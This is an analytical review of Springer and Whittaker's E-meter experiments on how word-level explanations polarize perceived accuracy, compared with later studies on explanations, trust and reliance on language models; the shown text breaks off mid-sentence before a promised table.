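# Polarizing effects of algorithmic transparency: Springer and Whittaker's studies of explanation and trust

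## The emotion-rating system and the interviews that raised the question

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker reported that showing people how an algorithm had reached its result raised some users' opinion of its accuracy and lowered others', depending on whether the result had matched what each user expected.

Springer was then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Whittaker, a psychologist there, was his adviser. They had built the algorithm behind the E-meter, a web page that rated a person's writing from negative to positive as the person typed.

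Software that learns from data now helps choose people's routes to work and the posts they see, and informs some parole decisions. Most users cannot tell why it gives a particular answer. Academics, journalists and policymakers have called for transparency, and European data-protection law has raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation. Advocates hope that people who understand a system will judge it better and accept it more readily.

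Experiments before 2018 only sometimes supported this. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami found in 2009 that explanations improved people's view of a system. Two years later, Lim and Dey found that explanations could make people doubt a system that was right. Andrea Bunt and colleagues found in 2012 that some users thought explanations weren't worth the effort of reading, and René Kizilcec's 2016 study of grading suggested that the effect might depend on how far a result was from what the person expected. In *What Are You Hiding?*, a short early report on the E-meter, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tried to explain these conflicting results with a single account.

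Transparency here means showing users how an algorithm reached a result. The only form used in these studies was colouring each word of a text by its effect on the score. A mental model is a user's own theory of how a system works, which may be rough or wrong.

Expectation violation is the gap between the result a user thought was right and the result they saw the system give. Springer and Whittaker measured it with two questions, one about how positive or negative the user felt the writing was and one about how the E-meter had rated it. The violation is the absolute difference between the two answers. For example, a user who felt the writing was "Strongly Negative" (1) and read the meter as "Slightly Negative" (3) has a violation of 2. Users answered both questions after watching the meter move, so the result they saw may have influenced the "expectation" they reported.

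Measured accuracy is how close a system's outputs come to the correct answers in a test. Perceived accuracy is how accurate users say the system is, and it can be high even when the outputs are random. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) gave 12 people an earlier E-meter whose gauge moved at random each time they typed a word of more than four letters. The median rating was 5 out of 7, or "Slightly Accurate". Several people tested the system by typing a happy word to see whether the gauge rose, and still found it fairly accurate. Trust is how trustworthy users say a system is. The studies of the later, working E-meter asked about trust and accuracy separately. A person might think a system is usually right and still not want to rely on it.

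### How the E-meter scores a text

The later E-meter did respond to what people wrote. Its training data came from EmotiCal, a mood-tracking app whose users wrote short entries about their day and rated their own mood from −3 to 3. Springer and Whittaker took 6,249 entries from 164 people and cut each word down to its stem, so that "argue", "argued" and "arguing" counted as one item. They kept the 600 stems that best predicted mood and fitted a linear regression, which gives each stem a single fixed number, its weight. The prediction for a new text is then a sum:

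predicted mood = a constant + the weights of all the listed words in the text

Each time a user finishes a word, the program looks up its stem in a list. If the stem is on the list, the program adds its weight to the total. It then converts the −3 to 3 scale to a 0 to 100 scale and moves the gauge. The program does not use word order or grammar, so "happy" has the same weight in "I was happy" as in "nobody there was happy".

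To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model on 85 per cent of the entries and tested it on the rest. The predictions accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's moods (an R-squared of 0.25). The mean error was 0.95 on the six-point range, or about 16 points out of 100. The researchers measured this error on EmotiCal diary entries, and it could have been larger or smaller on the longer pieces that people later typed into the E-meter.

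Predicting a writer's own mood from text was still hard in April 2026. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) described a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that ranked first overall among 25 teams in a contest on self-rated feelings, though five teams did better on valence, the pleasantness of a feeling. Its valence predictions correlated with the writers' own ratings at 0.667, while the E-meter's R-squared of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Its mean error was 0.595 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 15 per cent of the range, only slightly below the E-meter's 16 per cent. The comparison is loose because the texts and the people were different, but the E-meter's mistakes seem to come at least as much from the difficulty of the task as from the simplicity of the model.

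The researchers chose emotion partly because systems make mistakes when rating it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) argued that a domain full of errors lets researchers watch how people make sense of them. People also know their own feelings, so they can check the system's answer in a way that a patient usually cannot check a diagnosis.

The linear model was also a deliberate choice. Researchers often explain a neural network with a simpler model that only approximates it. The E-meter's coloured words can show nearly the whole calculation, so if users think less of the system after seeing them, a misleading explanation is unlikely to be the cause.

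The researchers made two versions. Document-level feedback shows one overall score for the text on a gauge, which fills to the right and turns green as the writing becomes more positive, and empties to the left and turns red as it becomes more negative. Word-level feedback shows the same gauge and highlights each word the model counted, green for positive weights and orange or red for negative ones, with the colour varying by strength. The highlights stay on the page, so a user can reread a finished text and try to reconcile the words with the score. Both versions give the same text the same score.

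### Twelve students thinking aloud

Springer and Whittaker expected word-level feedback to help. To see how people made sense of it, they recruited 12 students, average age 19.5, who took part for course credit. Each student thought aloud while writing at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week, then answered a questionnaire and an interviewer's questions. Six saw word-level feedback as they wrote. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished the questionnaire, when a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" appeared. Pressing it revealed the word-level highlighting. Each session took about 50 minutes, and at the end the students marked the meter's errors on a printout. Two sessions had no audio, which left ten recordings to analyse.

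The gauge alone left many of the students guessing. Only half of those who started with it formed an accurate mental model. Participant 11 wondered whether the meter was picking up "tone in my voice", a reasonable guess for someone talking the whole time, or whether the movement was fake. (The second guess would have been correct for the random E-meter.)

Participant 10 could not interpret the gauge either, and called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the highlighting, the student worked out that the meter rated the text word by word and took little account of context. The student used this to explain a mistake, reasoning that the words "my best friend" had pushed up the score of a text about that friend's arrest. Oddly, this was reassuring, even though the student had found a serious limitation that would produce more such mistakes. The error now had a cause the student could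 understand, and the student went from complaining about the meter to something closer to making excuses for it.

Participant 8 already had a theory when pressing the same button, which was that some words counted as positive and some as negative, and that the meter showed the ratio between them. The colours did not fit this theory. "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart," the student said, and the researchers took their title from the remark.

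An example with invented weights shows how that can happen. Suppose a text contains four mildly positive words, "friend" (+0.3), "music" (+0.2), "dinner" (+0.2) and "home" (+0.3), and one strongly negative word, "angry" (−1.6). Let the constant be zero and ignore every other word. Participant 8's theory counts four positive words against one negative and predicts a clearly positive score, perhaps 80 out of 100. The E-meter adds the weights:

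0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 1.6 = −0.6

A score of −0.6 appears as 40 on the 0 to 100 gauge, below the midpoint. With document-level feedback, the user sees only the 40, which may look about right if the evening ended in a quarrel. The user can keep believing the ratio theory because there are no colored words to count. With word-level feedback, the user sees four green words, one red word and a gauge below the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

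The explanation therefore unsettled a theory that was partly wrong. Participant 8 correctly thought that the model codes words as positive or negative, but misunderstood how it combines them. The strength of each colour gave a clue to the weights, but counting coloured patches is much easier than adding up shades. In *Progressive Disclosure*, a companion paper on the same interviews, Springer and Whittaker (2018) reported that four of the 12 students saw a discrepancy between the highlighted words and the overall score. One of them, participant 6, noticed more green words than the slightly negative score seemed to allow and correctly concluded that the meter was "weighing certain words", with "upset" having an especially strong effect. Participants 6 and 8 met much the same puzzle, but participant 6 came away with a better mental model, while participant 8, at least in the remarks the researchers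 quote, came away with none.

Users can therefore lose confidence as they come to understand the system better, or at least as they drop a mistaken belief about it. Whether this loss should count as a harm depends on what their earlier confidence was based on.

### The trouble with "I"

Some objections concerned single words. The model gave "I" a slightly negative weight, and the word appeared often because the students were writing about their own lives. Participant 8 supposed that yellow must mean neutral, because "I" was yellow. Participant 6 could not understand the marking. Participant 5 tried to justify it, speculating that people might write more objectively about positive experiences.

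Springer and Whittaker defended the meter's rating here, citing research that links first-person singular pronouns to depression and negative mood. Later evidence supports the link but shows that it is weak. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled data from 4,754 people in six laboratories and found a correlation of 0.10 between depression and using these pronouns, or about 1 per cent of the variation. Most of the correlation reflected a general tendency towards negative emotion. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) came closer to the E-meter's task by asking 457 students to write about either a very sad or a very happy event. First-person singular words made up 10.54 per cent of the sad texts and 8.26 per cent of the happy ones. In a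 100-word text, the difference is about two words, while writers within each group typically varied by about four.

The small negative weight is thus defensible as an average over many writers. It provides very little information about any one "I" in a student's paragraph, but the students naturally read the highlight as a judgment of that particular use. The researchers called the marking "objectively correct", which is a fair description of the regression but a bit hard on the students. Their objection shows that an explanation can reduce a system's credibility without exposing any malfunction, simply by revealing a pattern that users find implausible.

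### How far twelve interviews go

Interviews like these are good for finding out how a reaction arises. The recordings capture the reasons people gave and the order of events, in which people had a theory, then saw the colours, then felt relief or doubt. A questionnaire would probably have missed the ratio theory. The researchers had also expected the highlighting to help and reported their surprise when it sometimes did not, which counts in the study's favour.

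The interviews cannot show how common each reaction is. In their paper on the random meter, Springer and colleagues called 12 participants "far too small" a sample for an accurate quantitative picture of a population. If participants 3 and 8, whom the researchers quote as troubled by the highlighting, were the only such cases among the ten recordings, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share among similar students would run from about 3 to 56 per cent. The setting may also have encouraged doubt, since people who must voice every thought probably inspect an explanation more closely than people using an app at home.

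The before-and-after comparison also has a gap. The students who began with the gauge answered the questionnaire before they saw any highlighting, so no second accuracy rating confirms the changes in participants 8 and 10. The evidence for those changes is what the two participants said and how the researchers interpreted it.

In the 12 students' questionnaire answers, expectation violation and perceived accuracy correlated at −0.748. The further the meter's rating fell from a student's own, the less accurate the student thought it was. With so few people, the plausible range is wide, from roughly −0.3 to −0.9, and the direction is hardly surprising, since a user who disagrees with a rating will tend to call it inaccurate. This correlation doesn't show whether highlighting changes the relationship. To find out, Springer and Whittaker needed separate groups and more people, so they recruited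 41 users online.

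## The experiment: when word-level explanation raised or lowered perceived accuracy

Springer and Whittaker recruited the 41 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. All had passed a brief mental-health screening, and each received $3.33 for a session that took 13 minutes on average. The web page randomly assigned each person to document-level or word-level feedback and gave them the same writing task as in the interviews. Their texts averaged 108 words.

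People with document-level feedback never saw a highlighted word, unlike the interviewed students who began with the gauge. People with word-level feedback learned at the start that the colours would show each word's contribution, and they saw the colours as they typed. The degrees of freedom in the published statistics imply 23 people in the document-level group and 18 in the word-level group.

Afterwards, everyone rated the meter's accuracy on a seven-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate", and its trustworthiness on a five-point scale. They also answered the two questions used to measure expectation violation, and wrote comments about what they liked, what they disliked and how they thought the meter worked. Across both versions, the median ratings were "Accurate", the second-highest answer, for accuracy and "Moderately Trustworthy" for trust.

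With document-level feedback, expectation violation and perceived accuracy correlated at −0.898, so the further the gauge ended up from where users thought it should be, the less accurate they rated the meter. With word-level feedback the correlation was only −0.175, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.488). Springer and Whittaker wrote that the correlation "disappears", which is a little strong, because with 18 people the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.3, but the link was clearly weaker than with document-level feedback.

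### The regression

A correlation shows how tightly two things go together and leaves open which version got the higher ratings. For that, Springer and Whittaker fitted a linear regression, which in this case amounts to one straight line for each group:

predicted accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736 × violation − 1.406 × version + 1.057 × violation × version

"Version" is 0 for document-level feedback and 1 for word-level feedback. The paper doesn't state this coding, but the opposite coding would contradict its description of the results. The last term, the interaction, allows the effect of violation to differ between the two groups. Together the terms account for about 55 per cent of the variation in the ratings (R-squared = 0.55).

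As printed, the two lines cross at a violation of 1.33 points (1.406 ÷ 1.057). Word-level users give lower ratings than the other group below that point and higher ratings above it.

The printed table probably contains a mistake. The p-value depends on the coefficient divided by its standard error, which measures how far the coefficient is from zero relative to its uncertainty. For violation, −1.736 ÷ 0.601 is −2.9, which should give a p-value of about 0.006, but the table has "< 0.0001". For version, −1.406 ÷ 0.198 is −7.1, which should give a tiny p-value, but the table has 0.007. The p-values fit if the coefficient and standard error printed in each of these rows belong in the other.

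The standard errors point the same way. The version coefficient is the difference between the two lines at zero violation, and a difference between two separate groups can't be more certain than the value for one of them. Its standard error must therefore exceed the intercept's, which is 0.377. The printed 0.198 fails that test and 0.601 passes it. The exchange remains an inference, since Springer reprinted the rows unchanged in his dissertation. Both readings give the same pattern:

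| Violation | Document-level (rows exchanged) | Word-level (rows exchanged) | Document-level (as printed) | Word-level (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

With the rows exchanged, the lines cross where the user and the meter disagree by 1.64 points. For a user who agrees exactly with the meter, the predicted accuracy rating is 7.0 with the gauge alone and 5.3 with highlighting. For a user who disagrees by three points, it is 2.8 with the gauge alone and 4.2 with highlighting.

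The evidence for the loss at the top of the table is stronger than the evidence for the gain at the bottom. At zero violation, the fitted loss from highlighting is 1.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 3.0. At a violation of three points, the fitted gain is 1.4. Springer and Whittaker did not test that gain separately, but the standard errors in their table set a minimum for its uncertainty, and even at that minimum the interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.9. Taken at face value, the data show that highlighting lowered ratings among users who agreed with the score, and that the loss shrank as disagreement grew. Highlighting likely raised ratings among the users who disagreed most, but 41 people were too few to establish this.

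The predicted 7.0 is also the top of the scale. Gauge-only users who agreed with the meter were already giving it the highest possible rating, so highlighting could lower their ratings but not raise them.

Springer and Whittaker use "polarizing" in the paper's title to mean that word-level highlighting raised some users' accuracy ratings and lowered others'. These opposite effects brought opinions closer together, not further apart as the word could suggest. Between zero and three points of violation, predicted document-level ratings fall by 4.2 points and word-level ratings by only 1.0. Their symposium paper, *What Are You Hiding?*, had used the better word, saying that transparency "compressed" perceptions of accuracy. That paper reports the same 41 people, correlations and regression table, so it can't count as a replication.

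### Why agreement with the score might not be enough

Springer and Whittaker begin their explanation with the mistakes that highlighting makes visible. Participant 30 wrote "I was not thrilled" and objected that the meter rated "thrilled" as very positive. The E-meter doesn't account for grammar, so the "not" made no difference. Highlighting keeps "thrilled" green on the page in the middle of a complaint, whereas a user with only the gauge might have noticed a small movement towards green that the next few words might have reversed.

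The system can misread several words in a text and still produce about the right total, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Users who see only the document-level total have no reason to suspect these errors, while users with word-level explanations see them marked alongside the same total.

Comments from word-level users who had agreed with their score to within a point fit this account. One disliked that the meter "cannot understand context". Another could not see how the colours produced the score, "because the rating did not correspond to the number of identified words". Much the same counting had confused participant 8 in the interviews. A third, quoted in the symposium paper, objected that "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." As with "I" in the interviews, the word's weight was an average over many writers and was a poor fit for this user.

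Among users who disagreed with the score, those who saw only the gauge had no information about how it was produced. One had described an awful experience and got the wrong rating, and doubted that the meter could measure the text's sentiment at all. Two others decided that it was responding to their typing speed. Users who saw the word-level explanation could at least see that the program was using their words, and one who disagreed with the result thought it had rated them "almost correctly".

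These comments show how opinions could have moved in each direction. They are weaker evidence that these reactions moved the averages, because the researchers looked for users who fitted each pattern. In the symposium paper, for instance, they examined people who had agreed with the score but still called the meter inaccurate. They also quote Participant 30, who had complained about "thrilled", later as an example of reassurance, saying that the meter "actually did a good job on the whole" despite getting several things wrong. Users can evidently notice an error without losing confidence in the meter, and the experiment doesn't explain why some of them kept that confidence.

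Springer and Whittaker drew a more general explanation from theories of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers cooperate by following unstated rules, one of which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied such rules by having people break them. When an acquaintance asked "How are you?", an experimenter would demand to know whether the question was about health, money, school work or peace of mind, and the acquaintance would become exasperated. On this view, coloured words answer a question the user already has when the meter gives a surprising score, but when the score looks right, an explanation nobody asked for may itself suggest that something is wrong.

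Springer and Whittaker also drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. In this model, people take a "central" route when they examine an argument carefully and a "peripheral" route when they rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the argument's length. Springer and Whittaker suggested that users rely on a rough idea of the system while it behaves as expected, and start to analyse it only when it does something odd.

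On Grice and Garfinkel's accounts, satisfied users should find the highlighting superfluous or annoying, but the quoted complaints are about particular words, missing context and sums that didn't add up. The persuasion model fits the results less well. If satisfied users were not looking closely, they should have been the least likely to notice a green "thrilled", yet theirs were the ratings that fell. Perhaps highlighting that stays on the page leads people to check it whether or not they are surprised. The researchers measured neither annoyance nor depth of thought, so they could say only that their results were consistent with the theories. A simpler explanation, that users rated the meter lower because they could see its errors, accounts for most of the results without either theory.

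A simpler possibility is that word-level users averaged two impressions when they rated accuracy. In the symposium paper, Springer and Whittaker note that the accuracy question covered the whole system, meaning the gauge and the highlighting together. Document-level users could judge only whether the total looked right, while word-level users could also judge dozens of individual words, some marked sensibly and some not. Patchy highlighting would then pull word-level ratings toward the middle whether the total was perfect or poor. This would compress the ratings as the regression shows, even if the explanations neither reassured nor unsettled anyone.

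Springer and Whittaker also conclude in the symposium paper that a system able to detect violated expectations as they happen could explain itself only at those moments. In the longer paper they acknowledged an ethical difficulty, since users who are content with a system may hold false beliefs about it that designers ought to correct. A user who sees only the gauge and gives it 7 out of 7 after a single text has very little evidence about how the meter will treat the next one. Seeing how the system scored a word like "thrilled" gives a user useful evidence about that, so a rating of 5.3 from someone who saw the explanation may be better informed.

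### Problems with the claim

Springer and Whittaker wrote that word-level transparency had an "overall negative effect" on perceived accuracy. They based this on the version coefficient, but in a regression with an interaction, that coefficient gives the effect only where violation is zero. Matt Golder, a political scientist who has co-written a book on such models, warns against reading it as an effect on people in general. He and two co-authors found this mistake in 63 of 101 cases in a survey of articles from three leading political science journals. Here the average effect depends on how much disagreement there is. By the exchanged figures, highlighting would lower ratings by 0.7 points if everyone were one point away from the meter, and raise them by 0.4 if everyone were two points away. Neither paper gives the average rating for each version, so neither supports a claim about the overall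 effect.

A more serious problem is that users answered the violation questions only after using the meter, so the version they saw may have changed their answers. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, showed that this kind of measurement can distort an estimated interaction, and that without further assumptions it may be impossible to tell from the data whether the true interaction is positive or negative.

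An invented case shows how this could happen here. Suppose someone feels that a text is negative (2 on the seven-point scale) and reads the meter as slightly positive (5). With the gauge alone, this person reports a violation of 3 and rates the meter's accuracy at 3. With highlighting, the same person notices a lot of green, decides that the text is more mixed than it had seemed, and gives it a 4, which reduces the violation to 1. If the person still thinks the meter is mediocre and rates its accuracy at 4, the word-level group gains a user with low violation and a low rating. This lowers the left end of the word-level line, even though nobody who agreed with the meter has lost confidence in it.

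This is plausible, since Springer and Whittaker cite earlier work in which people deferred to a program's judgement of their own personality. Some users may also have shifted the meter's reading. Seventeen of the 41 said they had changed their writing to influence it, and anyone who edited until the reading looked right would have reported a smaller violation. The researchers added a yes-or-no variable for this to the regression and found no significant effect (a coefficient of −0.23, p = 0.61). That check shows that people who edited did not rate accuracy very differently from the rest, but their violation scores could still have been affected.

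Asking earlier also has a drawback. Blackwell and colleagues point out that a question asked before the treatment can change how people respond to it. A user who has just reported a mismatch, for example, will probably search the coloured words for its cause. A later study in Springer's dissertation nevertheless asked about violation before showing any highlighting.

The experiment randomly assigned who saw the colours, but not whose expectations the meter would violate. That depended on the person and the text. Someone with mixed feelings, or someone who writes "not thrilled" where another would write "upset", is more likely to get a score that seems wrong, and may differ in other ways that affect how they respond to highlighting. To show that violation itself changes the effect of an explanation, researchers would have to produce it deliberately, as *Does transparency matter when an AI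 system meets performance expectations?* (2026) did with 227 people on an online dating site.

The experiment also did not reproduce the event that gave the paper its title, the collapse of participant 8's theory. Word-level users saw the colours from the start, so they had no theory based on the gauge alone for the colours to contradict, and document-level users saw nothing that might have contradicted theirs. The experiment measured whether users agreed with a score, which they could do without any theory of how the meter produced it. In the abstract, Springer and Whittaker nonetheless say that transparency undermines confidence among users who "already have a model of system operation". The evidence that such theories collapse still comes from the interviews.

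Springer and Whittaker went furthest beyond their data when they suggested that, on balance, more transparency might lower the perceived accuracy of a highly accurate system. They reasoned that such a system would seldom violate expectations, so most of its users would fall at the left-hand end of the graph, where highlighting lowered perceived accuracy. But the people at that end were using the E-meter, which misread many words, and happened to get a total they agreed with. A highly accurate system might show users far fewer mistakes that could reduce their confidence. Springer and Whittaker list the E-meter's moderate error rate among their limitations and call for tests at other levels. When Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave people accurate ratings of job applicants in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), adding explanations made little difference to how closely people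 followed the ratings.

The regression is about perceived accuracy, not trust. Springer and Whittaker concluded that seeing individual errors "reduces confidence and system trust", but the two 2018 papers report only the median trust across all participants and don't compare trust between versions. A user who has watched "thrilled" turn green might rate the meter as less accurate and trust it less, but might equally trust it more after seeing what it gets wrong and when to ignore it.

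## What other researchers' experiments found

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), published two years before the E-meter papers, tested explanations in a setting where people had more to lose. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but got upset again when the instructor announced both the original and adjusted grades.

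Kizilcec recreated this sequence with 103 students in an online course. Each student submitted an essay for classmates to grade and also graded their own essay. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades, correcting for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Each student then saw the result on a web page with one of three randomly assigned amounts of explanation. The 39 students with low transparency were told in one sentence what their grade was and that it came from peers. The 34 with medium transparency read a short paragraph describing the correction. The 30 with high transparency also saw each classmate's raw grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

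On the same page, students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6 and counted a grade as violating expectations if it was more than two points below the student's own.

| Average trust (0 to 6) | Low transparency | Medium transparency | High transparency |
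|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Among students who saw the single sentence, those who were disappointed trusted the grading 1.16 points less than the others did. This gap disappeared among students who saw the paragraph, but returned almost in full among those who also saw the raw grades. Kizilcec suggested that people will accept a bad result from a procedure they think is fair, and that the raw grades drew attention back to the result. The raw grades may also have confused students, since those who saw them rated their understanding lower than those who saw only the paragraph.

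Averaged over all the students, the amount of explanation made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42). A researcher who had not recorded the students' expectations would have concluded that explaining the algorithm had no effect on trust.

Kizilcec's medium explanation, a paragraph, had an effect similar to the E-meter's highlighting. Trust and disappointment correlated at −0.59 among users who saw a single sentence, but not detectably among those who saw the paragraph. Highlighting likewise weakened the link between disagreement and perceived accuracy. The two studies seem to differ on satisfied users. Springer and Whittaker found that highlighting lowered these users' ratings, while Kizilcec wrote that transparency did not affect their trust.

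That disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Trust among Kizilcec's satisfied students fell by 0.48 points between the single sentence and the paragraph. Kizilcec compared satisfied with disappointed students at each level of transparency, but did not report tests between levels. The published statistics imply that the low and high groups each had about as many satisfied as disappointed students. If the medium group did too, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of 0.1. The rise of 0.70 among disappointed students is about as uncertain. On this rough calculation, the only change clearly different from zero is the later drop of 0.95 among disappointed students who also saw the raw grades. With 15 to 20 students in each cell, Kizilcec could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust among the satisfied.

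There are also reasons to expect a real difference between the two studies. Kizilcec's paragraph described the correction as a remedy for bias and pointed to no specific wrong grade, so a satisfied student had nothing to object to, whereas the E-meter's colours showed users every word it misread. Kizilcec's trust score also included understanding, which a good explanation should raise by itself, and only one of its four questions was about accuracy.

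The raw grades are harder to reconcile with the E-meter results. Both the grades and the coloured words showed how an algorithm had handled one person's case, but the grades restored the gap that the coloured words seem to have narrowed. Perhaps a classmate's low mark gave disappointed students another reason to feel unfairly treated, whereas puzzled writers could see from a wrongly coloured word what had caused the mistake. The stakes also differed, since the grades counted towards a course certificate and nobody lost anything when the E-meter was wrong.

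One advantage of Kizilcec's design is that the students graded their own essays before they saw any explanation, so the explanation could not have changed the expectations they reported.

### Odd explanations and unexpected results

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the E-meter experiment. The later evidence comes from other tasks, and most of it covers only part of the claim.

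Explanations that look wrong lower a system's perceived accuracy. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with labels from a simulated classifier that was right either 95 or 70 per cent of the time. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes that supposedly marked what the classifier had used. For some of them the boxes covered eyes, ears and snouts, and for others they covered background or nondescript patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

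Students who saw the senseless boxes gave lower estimates on both measures than students who saw no boxes, although the classifier made the same number of mistakes for both groups. The sensible boxes did not detectably raise the estimates. This fits the complaints of satisfied E-meter users about words such as "thrilled", and it suggests that an explanation can make a system less credible even when its outputs are fine. Nourani and colleagues found no sign that the loss depended on how accurate the classifier was. That lends some support to Springer and Whittaker's guess that explanations could reduce trust in a very accurate system, at least if they look strange. But each combination of accuracy and explanation had only about ten students, too few to rule out a difference.

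Another part of the claim is that people need different explanations for expected and unexpected results. In *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), Riveiro and Thill showed 181 people the output of a program that sorted texts into categories. Factual explanations gave the reason for the chosen category, while counterfactual ones gave the reason for that category rather than another. Factual explanations suited expected outputs, but neither kind suited unexpected ones. This surprised the researchers, because people explaining things to each other often address what the listener had expected to happen.

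Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what explanation they would want, and most wanted none for an expected output. For unexpected outputs, participants agreed less on what they wanted, and those who answered in their own words leaned slightly towards an account of the system's internal workings. These preferences are not direct evidence about trust or perceived accuracy. They fit the idea that satisfied users find explanations superfluous, but a person can find an explanation superfluous without thinking any less of the system. They are harder to reconcile with the other half of the E-meter result, in which users who disagreed with the meter seemed to benefit from coloured words, a factual explanation of the kind that did not suit unexpected outputs.

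Hunsicker and colleagues came closest to testing the whole claim. Their 218 participants rated six job applicants with the help of an algorithm, and half saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills, had raised or lowered each of the algorithm's ratings. For three of the applicants, the algorithm's rating was 40 per cent too low, and the bars were wrong in the same direction. One chart, for example, showed a strong negative effect for a final grade that was above average. After each applicant, participants said how closely the algorithm's rating matched what they had expected and how much they trusted the algorithm.

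The researchers predicted that people would compare the charts with the CVs, notice the mismatch and lose trust. Wrong ratings did violate expectations, and violated expectations were associated with lower trust, but the charts did not detectably strengthen this chain. But the charts led participants to keep their own ratings closer to the algorithm's wrong ones. Visible errors in an explanation therefore don't always make people more sceptical. E-meter users could check the colours against their own feelings, which is much easier than checking a bar chart against a stranger's CV.

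Hunsicker and colleagues asked whether explanations made wrong outputs more surprising, whereas Springer and Whittaker's E-meter regression tested whether a given amount of surprise reduced trust less when people had an explanation. Hunsicker and colleagues' correlation table allows a rough check on the second question. If explanations lowered trust when outputs met expectations and raised it when they did not, seeing charts should correlate negatively with trust for accurate ratings and positively for inaccurate ones. The correlations were −0.05 and −0.01, respectively. This is evidence against a large effect of this kind on trust in this task, but not strong evidence, because the wrong ratings were only moderately more surprising than the right ones (3.36 against 2.74 on a five-point scale).

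### A weak positive average

Across many studies, people trust systems somewhat more when they are more explainable. Atf and Lewis's *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025) pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found an average correlation of about 0.20. At that level, explainability would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

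The results differed between studies by much more than chance would produce. I-squared, the share of the variation that reflects real differences, was 78 per cent. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation is between zero and 0.4 in most settings. Taken at face value, this means that explanation lowers average trust in few studies.

Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis provides very little evidence about opposite effects within a study. If an explanation reassures disappointed users and unsettles satisfied ones, each study's result already averages the two effects. Kizilcec's experiment, for example, would be entered as an effect near zero. Atf and Lewis did not separate people by whether the output had matched their expectations, and few of the original studies are likely to have recorded this, so the overall average neither supports nor contradicts the E-meter finding.

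The 0.20 is also not a reliable measure of the effect of adding an explanation. To be included, a study had to report statistics such as composite reliability, which describes how consistent a questionnaire's items are with one another. Some of the 90 studies may therefore have asked people how explainable a system seemed and how much they trusted it, and people who like a system tend to rate it highly on both.

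An average can hide the effects of users' expertise as well as their expectations. The *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reported that the effect of different types of explanation varied with users' expertise, and that long textual or numerical explanations tired and confused people.

### Language models that give reasons

Chatbots nearly always accompany an answer with reasons why it is right, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. Most of this text is not transparency by the definition used for the E-meter, although users often take it for that. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 16 people for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, treated ChatGPT's explanations as a roughly faithful account of how it works.

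Kim and colleagues then gave 308 people eight hard two-choice questions, each with an answer prepared in advance using chatbots from mid-2024. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The main measure was reliance, or how often people's final answer matched the chatbot's.

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 per cent and with wrong answers from 78 to 83 per cent. People rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Sources alone were better at helping people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers to 73 per cent and cutting agreement with wrong ones to 68 per cent. However, most participants never clicked on a link, and the links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.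 *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly.

Kim and colleagues did not ask people what they expected before showing the chatbot's answer, but their choice of questions offers a hint. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each question correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the one people already found plausible. An explanation raised agreement by 11 points when the answer was right and probably surprising, and by 5 points when it was wrong and probably expected. This looks a little like the reassuring half of the E-meter result, but agreement with the wrong answers had less room to rise. Explanation did not lower agreement in either case.

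Some newer models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. To see whether reading it helps, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek's R1 model, and half of the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and they judged whether each answer was correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted follows from the published accuracy figures:

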